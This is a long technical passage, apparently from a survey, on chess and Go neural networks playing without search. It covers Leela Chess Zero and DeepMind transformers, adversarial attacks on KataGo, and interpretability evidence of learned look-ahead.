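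The teacher was also weaker than Stockfish normally is, because it spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, even bad ones, or about 1.5 seconds per position. Stockfish was 224 points stronger when it could divide the same total time freely among the moves.

Leela's policy network was about as strong as the largest transformer. It was more than ten times as fast because it needs one evaluation to choose a move, while the transformer needs about 30. Leela with 400 simulations took about twice as long as the transformer and was 559 Elo points stronger, so the transformer's expected score against it is about 4%. On this hardware, playing without search saved little time unless the program used a policy network.

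The puzzle scores rank the players differently from the ratings. The largest transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but was rated 171 points lower. It also solved far more than Leela's policy, although the two had nearly the same rating. Puzzles have a single winning move, while many positions in an ordinary game have several reasonable ones.

A search of 400 simulations is short: it would take five milliseconds at the speed Silver and colleagues reported for AlphaZero's match hardware. Braun tested the small AlphaZero-style network described earlier with longer searches, in matches against Stockfish 13 with fixed search limits. The resulting ratings belong to a different pool from those above.

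| Simulations per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (raw policy) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The first hundred simulations account for half of the total gain. The gain at each step is approximate, because Braun played each version against two opponents and the two estimates differed by up to 128 points.

### What kind of network T82 is

The Leela player in the tournament used a network called T82. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional, like AlphaZero's network, with each layer passing information between neighboring squares. But Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, describe it as a transformer, in which attention heads let every square draw on information from any other square within a single layer.

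T82 is a transformer. It has 24 attention heads per layer, which is the "24h" in its full name, T82-768x15x24h, and Jenner and colleagues examined them one by one. Convolutional networks don't have attention heads. The mistake of calling T82 convolutional may come from Leela Chess Zero's download page, *Best Networks*, which lists the dimensions of its transformers under "Filters" and "Blocks", terms that normally describe convolutional networks.

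The tournament therefore compared two kinds of transformer, and T82 had also learned by distillation, from an earlier network's search results. One remaining difference is that Leela's networks receive the seven previous positions as well as the current one. This probably matters little, because T82 stayed as strong as before when Jenner and colleagues retrained it to play without this history.

Ruoss and colleagues' networks lack the history too, so they cannot tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The program checks for this separately. The network also needs help to finish won games. All forced mates count as 100%, and the top bin begins at an advantage of about 13 pawns, so the network can switch between winning plans without completing one. If its five best moves all score above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirms this, the program plays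 Stockfish's choice. The networks' ratings therefore reflect a little search, but only in positions that are already won.

### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

Ruoss and colleagues first titled their paper *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They based the claim of grandmaster strength on a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans. In the final version, that rating comes from 174 games of blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes.

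The essay *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* questions what this rating means. To become a grandmaster, a player must reach a FIDE rating of 2500. The essay's guess is that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for players of the same skill, which would still put the network above 2500. But it describes this conversion as unreliable for strong players. Lichess also does not pair bots with people automatically, so the network played only people who had chosen to challenge a bot, and they may not be typical players.

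The researchers replied in the comments that their program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost 2 of 365 games against humans of all levels. The essay's author then accepted the claim. The six straight wins are good evidence that the program was stronger than that grandmaster at blitz, since an equally strong player would lose all six games less than once in 64 such matches. The 365-game record is harder to interpret because many of the opponents were weak. Another commenter, a regular on Lichess, wrote that most grandmasters there have blitz ratings of 2600 to 2800.

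None of this evidence covers slow games. Extra time lets a human check a line of play that looked good at first, but it doesn't help a network that evaluates each position only once. One commenter asked for games against strong humans at tournament time limits. More than two years later, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) noted in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that nobody had tested any network of this type in classical chess, and they prefer the word "master".

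The evidence that Leela's networks reach grandmaster level is no better. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies that label to the policy of a Leela network called BT4 and reports that it won all five games against a human rated above 2100. If no games were drawn, a player of 2300 strength, well below grandmaster level, would have roughly a one-in-four chance of winning all five against a 2100 player. Jenner and colleagues cite a Lichess bot that used only a Leela policy and passed a rating of 2600 in both blitz and the somewhat slower rapid games. They judge it far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best humans.

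The final version of Ruoss and colleagues' paper claims grandmaster strength only against human opponents. Their network played at that level in online blitz, but its strength in slow games remains unknown. Its 2299 rating comes from games against other programs, which form a separate rating pool.

### Leela's reply and the Chessformer results

The first version of DeepMind's paper did not compare its network with Leela. In February 2024, the Leela Chess Zero team responded with a blog post, *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network*, which used puzzles rated from 2200 to 2800. Leela's latest networks, using one-ply value play, solved more of these puzzles than DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer. BT4 also beat the transformer using only its policy, although the team estimates that value play is typically about 150 Elo points stronger than policy play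 on puzzles.

The team ran 1,000 puzzles and read DeepMind's scores off a figure in the paper, so the networks were not tested on exactly the same puzzles. Puzzle scores are also an unreliable guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle scores rose while its rating fell by about 260 points.

Later studies compared networks by having them play each other. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) played 1,000 games between each version of their network and DeepMind's largest. With DeepMind's network fixed at a rating of 2299, their 243-million-parameter network, an early Chessformer, rated 2347 when choosing moves by policy and 2385 when choosing them by one-ply value. Monroe and colleagues then held a tournament with 200 games between each pair of players, again fixing DeepMind's network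 at 2299.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, one-ply value | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Leela-CF, policy | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Leela-CNN, one-ply value | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Leela-CNN, policy | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 |

Leela-CNN is an older convolutional network of about the same size as Leela-CF. Leela-CF's policy led DeepMind's transformer by 75 points while using 1/56 of the computation. The lead is not much larger than the margins of error, but the earlier 1,000-game match also favored the Chessformer policy. The operation counts for value play assume 20 legal moves per position; the usual estimates are 30 to 35, which would make the policy's advantage in computation even larger.

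These results do not show that visit counts are a better target than Stockfish's assessments, because the two projects also used different architectures, positions and amounts of data. Monroe and Chalmers had 500 million games available, fifty times as many as ChessBench, and their network was designed for chess, while Ruoss and colleagues deliberately used a standard one.

Leela-CF's one-ply value rating of 2466 is almost the same as the 2470 that AlphaZero reached with 400 simulations in DeepMind's tournament. AlphaZero did not play in Monroe and colleagues' tournament, so the comparison depends on how well the two rating scales match. They appear to match well, because DeepMind's two smaller transformers played in both tournaments and received similar ratings, 2025 and 2259 in one and 2044 and 2257 in the other.

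AlphaZero's ratings have been less stable. Monroe and Chalmers copied ratings of 1620 for AlphaZero's policy and 1853 for its value play from Ruoss and colleagues, presumably from an earlier version of the paper. The final version gives 1777 and 1992 with the same anchor. Shifts of about 150 points make a four-point difference between tournaments meaningless. Leela-CF probably plays near the level of AlphaZero with a short search, but only a direct match could show which is stronger.

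The computation is easier to compare. Monroe and Chalmers count 1.77 billion operations per evaluation for AlphaZero's network, so 400 simulations take about 708 billion. By their count, Leela-CF's value play takes 152 billion, or 266 billion with 35 legal moves. The better network thus roughly matched the strength of a short search with less computation per move, but that search used an old and much smaller network. T82 with 400 simulations reached a rating of 2858 in DeepMind's tournament, nearly 400 points above Leela-CF's value play if the rating scales match.

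In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues still described Leela's Chessformer as the strongest searchless chess network. They trained it further by having it play against itself without search, and its strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

### How architecture raised raw strength

Convolutional networks have trouble relating distant squares on a chessboard. A bishop on a1 can attack h8 in one move, but if each layer passes information only to adjacent squares, the network needs at least seven layers to connect the two corners. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the project's convolutional networks often missed ideas involving distant squares.

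A transformer can connect the corners in one layer, but it has to learn which connections matter. For each pair of squares *i* and *j*, an attention head computes a score that determines how much information flows from *j* to *i*. The Chessformer adds a second term to this score:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}$$

Here *q*<sub>*i*</sub> and *k*<sub>*j*</sub> are lists of *d* numbers that the network computes from its current information about the two squares. The bias *b*<sub>*ij*</sub> depends on the whole position. To calculate it, the network compresses the board into a short list of numbers, then uses this list to mix learned 64-by-64 templates into a separate table of 4,096 biases for each head.

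The bias lets the network adapt the connections between squares to the position. The network can pass more information between distant squares on a diagonal when the diagonal is open than when pawns block the board. In one of Leela-CF's heads, the biases cover many kinds of movement early in the game and mainly king moves later, when the king becomes an active piece. The Leela team called this component "smolgen", and Monroe and colleagues call it Geometric Attention Bias.

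The project's records show how raw policy strength changed as the architecture developed. The ratings are relative to T78, the strongest convolutional network.

| Network | Main change | Policy Elo | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | Convolutional | 0 | 12.5 |
| BT1 | First transformer | +13 | 5.6 |
| BT2 | Position-dependent biases, more heads | +123 | 4.0 |
| BT3 | More heads, whole board available from the start | +179 | 4.2 |
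| BT4 | Twice the size | +270 | 7.6 |

Switching to a transformer hardly raised playing strength at first, but it cut computation by more than half. Most of the gain in strength came from later changes. Architecture may not explain the whole gain, because the page does not show that the networks learned from equally good games. Monroe and colleagues found that a stronger teacher matters far more than the type of network guiding the teacher's search.

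To isolate the effect of position encoding, which is how a network represents where the squares lie in relation to one another, they trained small transformers on the same data with different encodings. Compared with a baseline network that learned a separate label for each square, fixed biases based on the distance and direction between squares added 40 Elo points, and position-dependent biases added 83. A smaller network with position-dependent biases matched the baseline using about 60% of the computation. The experiment therefore supports attributing about 80 Elo points to architecture in small networks, rather than the full 270.

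DeepMind's comparison of architectures makes convolutional networks look weaker than they are. A convolutional network trained on ChessBench solved 17% of puzzles, compared with 83% for a transformer. Ruoss and colleagues warn that they had not tuned the convolutional network, and Leela-CNN's policy solves 82% of a similar set.

### A better network in a searching engine

A stronger raw network also makes the searching engine stronger, as it did in Hex. Monroe and colleagues ran 2,000 games at each of three time limits between Leela using Leela-CF and Leela using Leela-CNN. Both versions had the same time, so the newer network could also have benefited from needing less computation per evaluation.

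At the shortest limit, the Leela-CF version was 112 Elo points stronger than Leela-CNN, with 846 wins, 223 losses and 931 draws. At the longest, which allowed Leela-CNN about 640,000 simulations per game, it was 105 points stronger. Leela with Chessformer networks also won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a series of online tournaments between engines, against fields that included Stockfish.

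Without search, Leela-CF led Leela-CNN by 278 points with its policy output and 298 with its value output. With search, the lead was less than half as large. Search can correct many of the weaker network's mistakes, and the frequent draws between strong engines also narrow the gap. The two tournaments used different openings and opponents, so they do not measure how much each effect contributes.

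## Long forced sequences in chess and Go: where networks without search fail

Ratings average over many kinds of position, and in most of them several moves are good enough. In a forced sequence, however, each move leaves the opponent one or very few replies, and a single inexact move can spoil the result. A search can often follow such a sequence to its end because the tree hardly branches, but a raw network has to choose the first move without playing out the rest.

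### Checkmates in one to five moves

Miłosz and colleagues measured how a raw network's accuracy changes with sequence length. They tested BT4, a released Leela network with the same published dimensions as Leela-CF, on Lichess puzzles in which the player to move can force checkmate. They used 20,000 puzzles for each length from one to four moves, and 4,465 for five moves.

In a mate in four, the network has to find four moves, and the puzzle supplies the opponent's replies. The puzzle counts as solved only if all four of the network's moves preserve the forced mate. If several moves would preserve it at some point, any of them counts.

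The puzzles of up to four moves came from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, in which Lin and colleagues had tested the same network.

| Length of mate | Solved, Miłosz and colleagues | Solved, Lin and colleagues | First move correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 89.0% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 77.6% | 83.3% |
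| 5 | 58.0% | 70.7% | 75.2% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the first set of results. Solving a mate in five means finding the first move and then solving a mate in four. If the mates in four that arise this way are as hard as those in the test, the network finds the first move in 58.0/77.2, or about 75%, of the mates in five.

The decline occurs because the first move becomes harder to find as the mate gets further away. Small risks adding up over several moves cannot explain it, since a network that found every move as reliably as it finds a mate in one would solve 99.7% of the mates in five. When the mate is nine plies away, the network still chooses correctly three times out of four, which is far better than chance.

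The two tests' results differ most for mates in five. Lin and colleagues do not say how they scored the puzzles. Accepting only the listed solution would explain their lower figures for short mates, but would make their higher figure for mates in five harder to explain. Lichess's mate-in-five category also includes longer mates, which Miłosz and colleagues removed, and leaving them in should have lowered the score. In both tests, scores fall from mates in one to mates in four, but the size of the drop at five is uncertain.

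### Two problems with imitating a search

BT4 learned its policy from search visit counts. Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why this is poor training for a network that will play without search.

Visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move. Suppose a sacrifice wins by force, but a search takes 350 of its 600 simulations to find the win. Even if the remaining 250 all go to the sacrifice, another move may have more visits, and a network trained on these counts learns to prefer that move.

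The best move for a player that searches can be wrong for one that does not. Suppose a sacrifice leads to mate in five but loses if the follow-up goes wrong. A program that can calculate the mate should play the sacrifice, but a raw network that completes such mates 58% of the time would do better with a quiet move that wins 80% of the time.

The second reason is that the training positions come from games in which both sides searched, while a raw network makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. DAgger addresses this problem in imitation learning by collecting training positions from the learner's own play.

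Miłosz and colleagues also cite evidence from a smaller Leela network that middle layers sometimes find the winning move and later layers override it. They suggest that training on the results of games played without search could correct this.

### Fine-tuning by self-play without search

To test this, they continued training BT4 on games that it played against itself, with no tree search at any stage. The program played 1,024 games at once and picked moves at random according to the network's probabilities. After each move, it used the network's value output to judge whether the move had turned out better or worse than expected:

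$$A = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s)$$

Here *s* is the position before the move, *s′* is the position after it, and *v* is the expected score for the player to move, counting a draw as half a win. If the network predicts a score of 0.60 before a sacrifice and 0.05 for the opponent after it, then *A* = (1 − 0.05) − 0.60 = 0.35. Training raises the probability of moves with positive *A* and lowers the probability of moves with negative *A*.

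This method on its own tends to put nearly all the probability on one move, after which the program no longer tries the others and cannot discover that one of them is better. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising:

$$\beta \sum_a P_{\text{base}}(a)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{base}}(a)}{P(a)}$$

*P*<sub>base</sub> is the original policy, *P* the policy in training, and *β* a constant, usually 0.01. Suppose the original policy gives two moves probabilities of 80% and 20%, and training changes these to 99.9% and 0.1%. The sum is then 0.88, and it grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero. The more common form of this penalty swaps the two policies in the formula. Its sum is only 0.22 in this example and never exceeds 0.223 however small the second probability becomes, so it does much less to stop training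 from eliminating the second move.

The first form is the same penalty Grill and colleagues found in search visit counts. But a tree search uses values from positions many moves ahead, while this training uses values from the position after one move.

The table compares several versions after 2,000 training steps on about two million positions. In all the self-play versions shown, the program also sampled moves less randomly once the value output indicated that the game was decided.

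| Training | Puzzles solved | Mates in four solved | Probability of the whole mate in four | Elo change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BT4 | 93.9% | 77.2% | 34% | 0 |
| Self-play, no penalty | 94.1% | 79.2% | 11% | +10 |
| Self-play, bonus for spreading probability evenly | 94.9% | 81.6% | 4% | −6 |
| Self-play, reversed penalty | 94.8% | 81.3% | 37% | +16 |
| Self-play, penalty as above | 94.9% | 81.4% | 41% | +12 |
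| Training on puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | not reported | not reported | −258 |

Most versions solved about 81% of the mates in four, but playing strength hardly changed. The largest gain was 17 ± 8 Elo points, from a version with the first penalty and ordinary sampling. That version scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. The true gain may be smaller, because this was the best result of many versions and the researchers trained each only once.

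One-ply value play, which looks one move ahead, had a larger effect, raising Leela-CF's rating by 92 points. The fine-tuning used the same kind of one-move comparison as a training signal but transferred only a small part of that gain to the policy.

The fourth column gives the geometric mean of the probability of playing the whole winning line when the program samples its moves from the policy. A few puzzles with a probability near zero lower this mean sharply. Without a penalty, the network solved more mates when it played its top move, but its mean probability for the full line fell by two thirds because it had become more certain even in positions where it was wrong.

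This could matter if the network later guides a search, because a search rarely visits moves with a very low prior. Miłosz and colleagues tested their networks only without search, so they did not measure whether fine-tuning made any of them better or worse at guiding one.

### Near misses

Across 100,000 puzzles of all kinds, the original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of 231,739 positions. The correct move was its second choice in 71% of these. Fine-tuning corrected about 29% of the mistakes where the correct move ranked second and 11% of those where it ranked third. It corrected none of the 186 mistakes where the correct move ranked sixth or lower, and none of the 390 where the network gave the correct move a probability below 5%.

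Fine-tuning mostly corrected mistakes in which the wrong move had only a small lead over the correct one. The median lead was 6.5 percentage points in these positions, compared with 24 points in positions that fine-tuning did not correct. Fine-tuning also introduced new mistakes. The version with the first penalty solved 1,405 puzzles that the original had failed, but failed 383 that the original had solved.

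A short search should therefore be good at correcting most of BT4's mistakes, since a second choice with a substantial prior soon receives visits. In some positions, the network's own value output would have been enough to find the right move. Miłosz and colleagues describe a queen sacrifice that forces mate in three. The policy ranks it third, but the value output gives the resulting position an expected score of 100%, against at most 62% for the alternatives. In five of their six worked examples, the value output favored the winning move over the one played by at least 17 percentage points. They chose all six from mistakes that fine-tuning had corrected, so the proportion is probably lower among mistakes in general.

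### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

The network in the last row of the table was trained only on puzzle solutions, for the same number of steps as the others. Its accuracy on unseen puzzles rated 2400 or higher rose from 60% to 68%, a gain about three times as large as the best from self-play. But in 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

Miłosz and colleagues attribute the collapse to training the network on a fixed set of outside positions instead of positions from its own games. Using puzzles may have been especially harmful because every puzzle contains a winning move and most game positions don't, so the network may have learned to play tactics that don't work.

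The result also limits what we can infer about playing strength from the mate tests. A raw network can improve at long forced sequences without winning more games, partly because such sequences are uncommon and partly because a player who misses a mate may still win later.

### Ladders

Go has forced sequences much longer than a mate in five. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group on the next move, the defender can prevent this only by adding a stone to the group, and the attacker then repeats the threat. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole group, but if it runs into one of the defender's other stones, the group usually escapes.

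A ladder in Go can cross the entire board and last more than fifty plies, so one distant stone can determine whether starting it is a good move or a serious mistake. Human beginners understand ladders after a few examples, but AlphaGo Zero learned them very late in training.

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian and colleagues measured how often their own AlphaZero-style program made ladder mistakes at different stages of training. They collected 100 games with ladders from an online server for Go programs, took the decisive position from each, and rotated and reflected these to get 800 positions. They tested the program with searches of 1,600 and 6,400 simulations.

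The mistake rate fluctuated widely. It usually fell while the training step size stayed constant, rose after each reduction, and then fell again. The longer search generally made fewer mistakes, but neither search eliminated them, even late in training. The paper concludes that the program "never fully mastered" such moves. An earlier version won all 20 games against four leading professionals, although weaknesses such as ladders gave its opponents a temporary advantage in some of them.

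All these tests used search, so they show that a network can fail on a long forced sequence even with search. Suppose the search sends 90% of its visits to the forced continuation at every ply of a ladder. After 50 plies, about 0.5% of the visits (0.9^50) remain on the line, which is 8 simulations out of 1,600, or 33 out of 6,400. If the share is 80% at each ply, a search of either size is unlikely to reach the end, in which case it has to rely on the network's evaluation of an unfinished ladder.

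Tian and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that convolutional networks have the wrong structure for ladders and memorize particular situations instead. Their network has about 40 layers that each pass information between neighboring points, which is enough to connect opposite edges of the board, so distance alone is probably not the obstacle. But the network also has to compute where the ladder leads. It has too few layers to compute a fifty-ply ladder at one ply per layer, so it would need some shortcut.

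KataGo avoids much of this problem by using ordinary program code to find ladders and giving the network the results as inputs. According to Wu, three of the network's 18 board inputs mark stones that a ladder can capture, in the current position and in the two before it. A fourth marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. KataGo therefore has the results of a small, specialized search even when it plays from its policy alone.

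A two-day training run without any of the Go-specific inputs, and without two minor rules about passing, finished 161 Elo points lower than the full version. It would have needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu did not measure the value of the ladder inputs separately.

### The circular-group weakness

Ladder inputs did not protect KataGo from a different kind of capture. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero did, but it played against KataGo instead of itself. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it took the reply from KataGo's policy network.

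The first adversary won by getting the raw network to pass too early, and a simple rule against premature passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. This adversary found a more serious weakness, and training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

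| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw policy) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo's raw policy plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 simulations KataGo is much stronger than any human. The adversary loses to amateurs, so its success against KataGo comes from exploiting a specific weakness rather than from playing Go well.

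People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The same strategy worked against Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modeled on AlphaGo Zero, running 100,000 simulations a move.

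### Why more search helps so little

The sequence leading to the capture is usually much shorter than a long ladder. Wang and colleagues sampled games that the adversary had won and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have saved the game. From there, the capture was on average about six moves away when KataGo used smaller searches, and about eight when it used ten million simulations.

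In six of the positions, it was only three moves away. KataGo chose a losing move in all six with 5,000 simulations, but with 500,000 it chose a winning move in five of them. In the sixth, one million simulations were not enough, but 2.5 million were. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five positions from games it had lost while using a million, and it chose a losing move every time.

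The main difficulty is therefore that the network misjudges the danger to the ring, not that the sequence is long. Its outputs also steer the search away from the moves that would reveal the mistake. This error is harder to correct than one in a chess position where the network ranks the right move a close second and its value output already favors that move.

The same error can persist in training. Suppose KataGo must play one particular move to save its ring, but the policy gives that move a probability of 1% and the value output is +0.98 whatever KataGo plays. When all values are equal, PUCT divides visits roughly in proportion to the prior, so a search of 4,096 simulations gives the saving move about 41 visits. The policy's training target for that move is then about 1% again.

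The search could break this cycle by following a line until the opponent captures the ring, when the value output should reflect the loss. But the same policy also proposes the opponent's moves in the tree. If it gives the capturing moves low probabilities, few simulations will reach the capture.

The results of finished games correct the network's value estimates only for positions that self-play reaches. Because the same network plays both sides, the opponent misjudges the same positions and will seldom attack the weakness, so few training games contain the results needed to correct it. Wang and colleagues did not trace how the weakness arose during KataGo's training, so this explanation is an inference from how the training works.

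KataGo's later training supports the view that ordinary self-play had not given the network the evidence it needed to resist the attack. In December 2022, the project began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original adversary's success then declined steadily. It won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 simulations a move.

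The correction did not cover every form of the attack. After further training against the updated networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same May 2023 network with 4,096 simulations, and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. It also needed more computation than before to achieve the same gain in win rate, so Wang and colleagues consider it possible that much more of this corrective training would make the attack require too much computation to be practical.

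Both weaknesses are still standard examples of mistakes by AlphaZero-style programs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites them together and adds that such programs have not settled a famously hard problem from the classic collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. The paper uses solvers to work out the true results of Go problems, so the programs can be judged without relying on another network's estimates.

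## Inside Leela Chess Zero: evidence of look-ahead in a single pass

Leela's raw networks find most forced mates, including many that begin with a sacrifice. Puzzle scores cannot show how the networks do this, because different calculations can produce the same move. Four studies have therefore examined the calculation by reading and altering the numbers inside the networks while they choose a move.

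### Three possible explanations

The simplest explanation is pattern recognition. The network may have learned that certain features of a position, such as a cornered king with a knight and a rook nearby, usually go with certain moves. If so, it would not need to represent any later move, and disturbing its information about a square that matters only later in the line should do little harm.

A network looks ahead if it represents a later move and that representation affects its current choice. Evidence for this must be causal, because a network can contain information about a later move without using it. The best test is to disturb that information and see whether the network stops choosing the right first move.

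Internal search is a stronger claim than look-ahead, because the network would have to generate several lines of play, evaluate them and compare them. Evidence for this would include representations of lines that the network rejects, and signs that it rejects them because of where they lead, such as to a strong reply by the opponent.

### One sacrifice, square by square

Jenner and colleagues studied T82, the Leela transformer that played in DeepMind's tournament. The network keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and each of its 15 layers updates all the lists, using attention heads to pass information between squares. At the end, a move's score depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers guessed that the lists for squares involved in later moves also store information about those moves.

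In the paper's main example, White has a mate in two. A knight moves to g6 and checks the black king in the corner. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file. On the third ply, White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

They tested this with a method called activation patching:

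1. Run the network on the position and record the probability of the right move.
2. Make a small change to the position that ruins the solution, and run the network on this altered copy.
3. Run the network on the original position again, but at one layer replace the list for a single square with the list from the altered copy. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the right move fall. For a probability *p*, the log odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

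The altered copy in the example differs on h6, which lies between h4 and the king, so a piece there blocks the rook's check. In the early layers, replacing the list for h6 does the most damage, because the information about the change has not yet spread. The most important square is h4 in the middle layers and g6, where the knight lands, in the late layers.

The same sequence appeared across 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, replacing the list for the third ply's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues used whichever other square had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. Replacing the lists for these squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to cut 50% to 37%.

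The way the researchers chose the altered copies makes this result more informative. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept a change only if it pushed Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but barely affected the output of a tiny network with 390,000 parameters. The experiment therefore traces information that affects Leela's choice of move but has little effect on a much weaker network.

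### How the later move reaches the earlier one

If information about the rook's move is on h4 in the middle layers, something must carry it to g6, where it can affect the score of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues disabled the network's 360 attention heads one at a time by patching, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. Each head has 4,096 connections, one for every ordered pair of squares. In 30% of the puzzles, this head's strongest connection ran from the landing square of the third ply to the landing square of the first.

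They then set that single connection to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. The intervention changes only one of about 1.5 million attention values, so such a large effect is hard to explain unless the connection carries information specific to the solution. But the effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network must also have other ways to find the right move.

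Other heads follow the way pieces move. The researchers found 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In puzzles that continue past the third ply, they took the heads matching the type of piece that would land on the third ply's target square and blocked them from carrying information out of that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect, which suggests that the network uses the matching heads to work out what the piece would do from its new square.

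A third test used a probe, a small model trained to read information from the network's numbers. Given the landing square of the first ply, *t*₁, the probe gives every square *y* a score:

$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1}) + c$$

Here *h*<sub>*y*</sub> is the network's list for square *y*, and training the probe determines the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c*. The probe predicts that the piece moved on the third ply will land on the square with the highest score. Applied after layer 12, it was right on 92% of puzzles held out of its training. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe could not have been computing the answer from the position by itself.

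A probe cannot show that the network uses the information it finds, and it might be able to predict the third ply from a trained network's ordinary information about attacks and open lines. The patching and attention experiments are therefore better evidence of look-ahead. Together, their results are hard to explain by pattern recognition that involves no later moves.

### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

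Jenner and colleagues kept 2.5% of 900,000 puzzles, choosing those in which the tiny network missed the player's moves, Leela found them, and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This was a reasonable way to test for look-ahead where it was most likely, but it cannot show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. They explicitly do not claim that it does so in every position.

The selection also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two plies land on the same square because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In the remaining 17%, most effects were similar but weaker. L12H12 was an exception, because cutting its other connections did more damage than cutting the one from the third ply's landing square to the first's. The clearest evidence of look-ahead in T82 therefore comes from sacrifices.

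### How far ahead the effect reaches

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. Each new landing square gets the next digit, and a repeated square reuses its digit. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three landing squares differ.

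The attention head L12H12 mattered most in puzzles of type 112, where the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to. Patching any single head had little effect in type 123, where all three moves land on different squares, or in type 122, where the player's second move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The network thus seems to use different components for different kinds of tactics. L12H12 also had more influence when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, had more influence when it did not.

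The fifth ply, which is the player's third move, also affected the choice of the first. The size of the effect depended on the moves just before it:

| Landing squares | What happens before or on the fifth ply | Effect of patching its landing square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent has just captured the piece the player moved | Strong |
| 11234 | The opponent has just moved to an unrelated square | Moderate |
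| 11233 | The player lands on the square the opponent has just moved to | Barely visible |

Cruz found the same order for the third ply. In some puzzles, L12H12 carried information directly from the fifth ply's landing square to the first ply's. The network therefore seems to apply a similar mechanism at different distances instead of learning each distance separately, but some groups of puzzles did not fit this account.

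The effects were small at the seventh ply, the player's fourth move. In one group of seven-ply puzzles, the probe predicted that ply's landing square only slightly better on T82 than on a random network. Yet the larger BT4 solved 71% of mates in five, which last nine plies, in Lin and colleagues' test and 58% in Miłosz and colleagues' test. If BT4's look-ahead has a similar limit, it must find the first move in many of these mates without representing the whole line.

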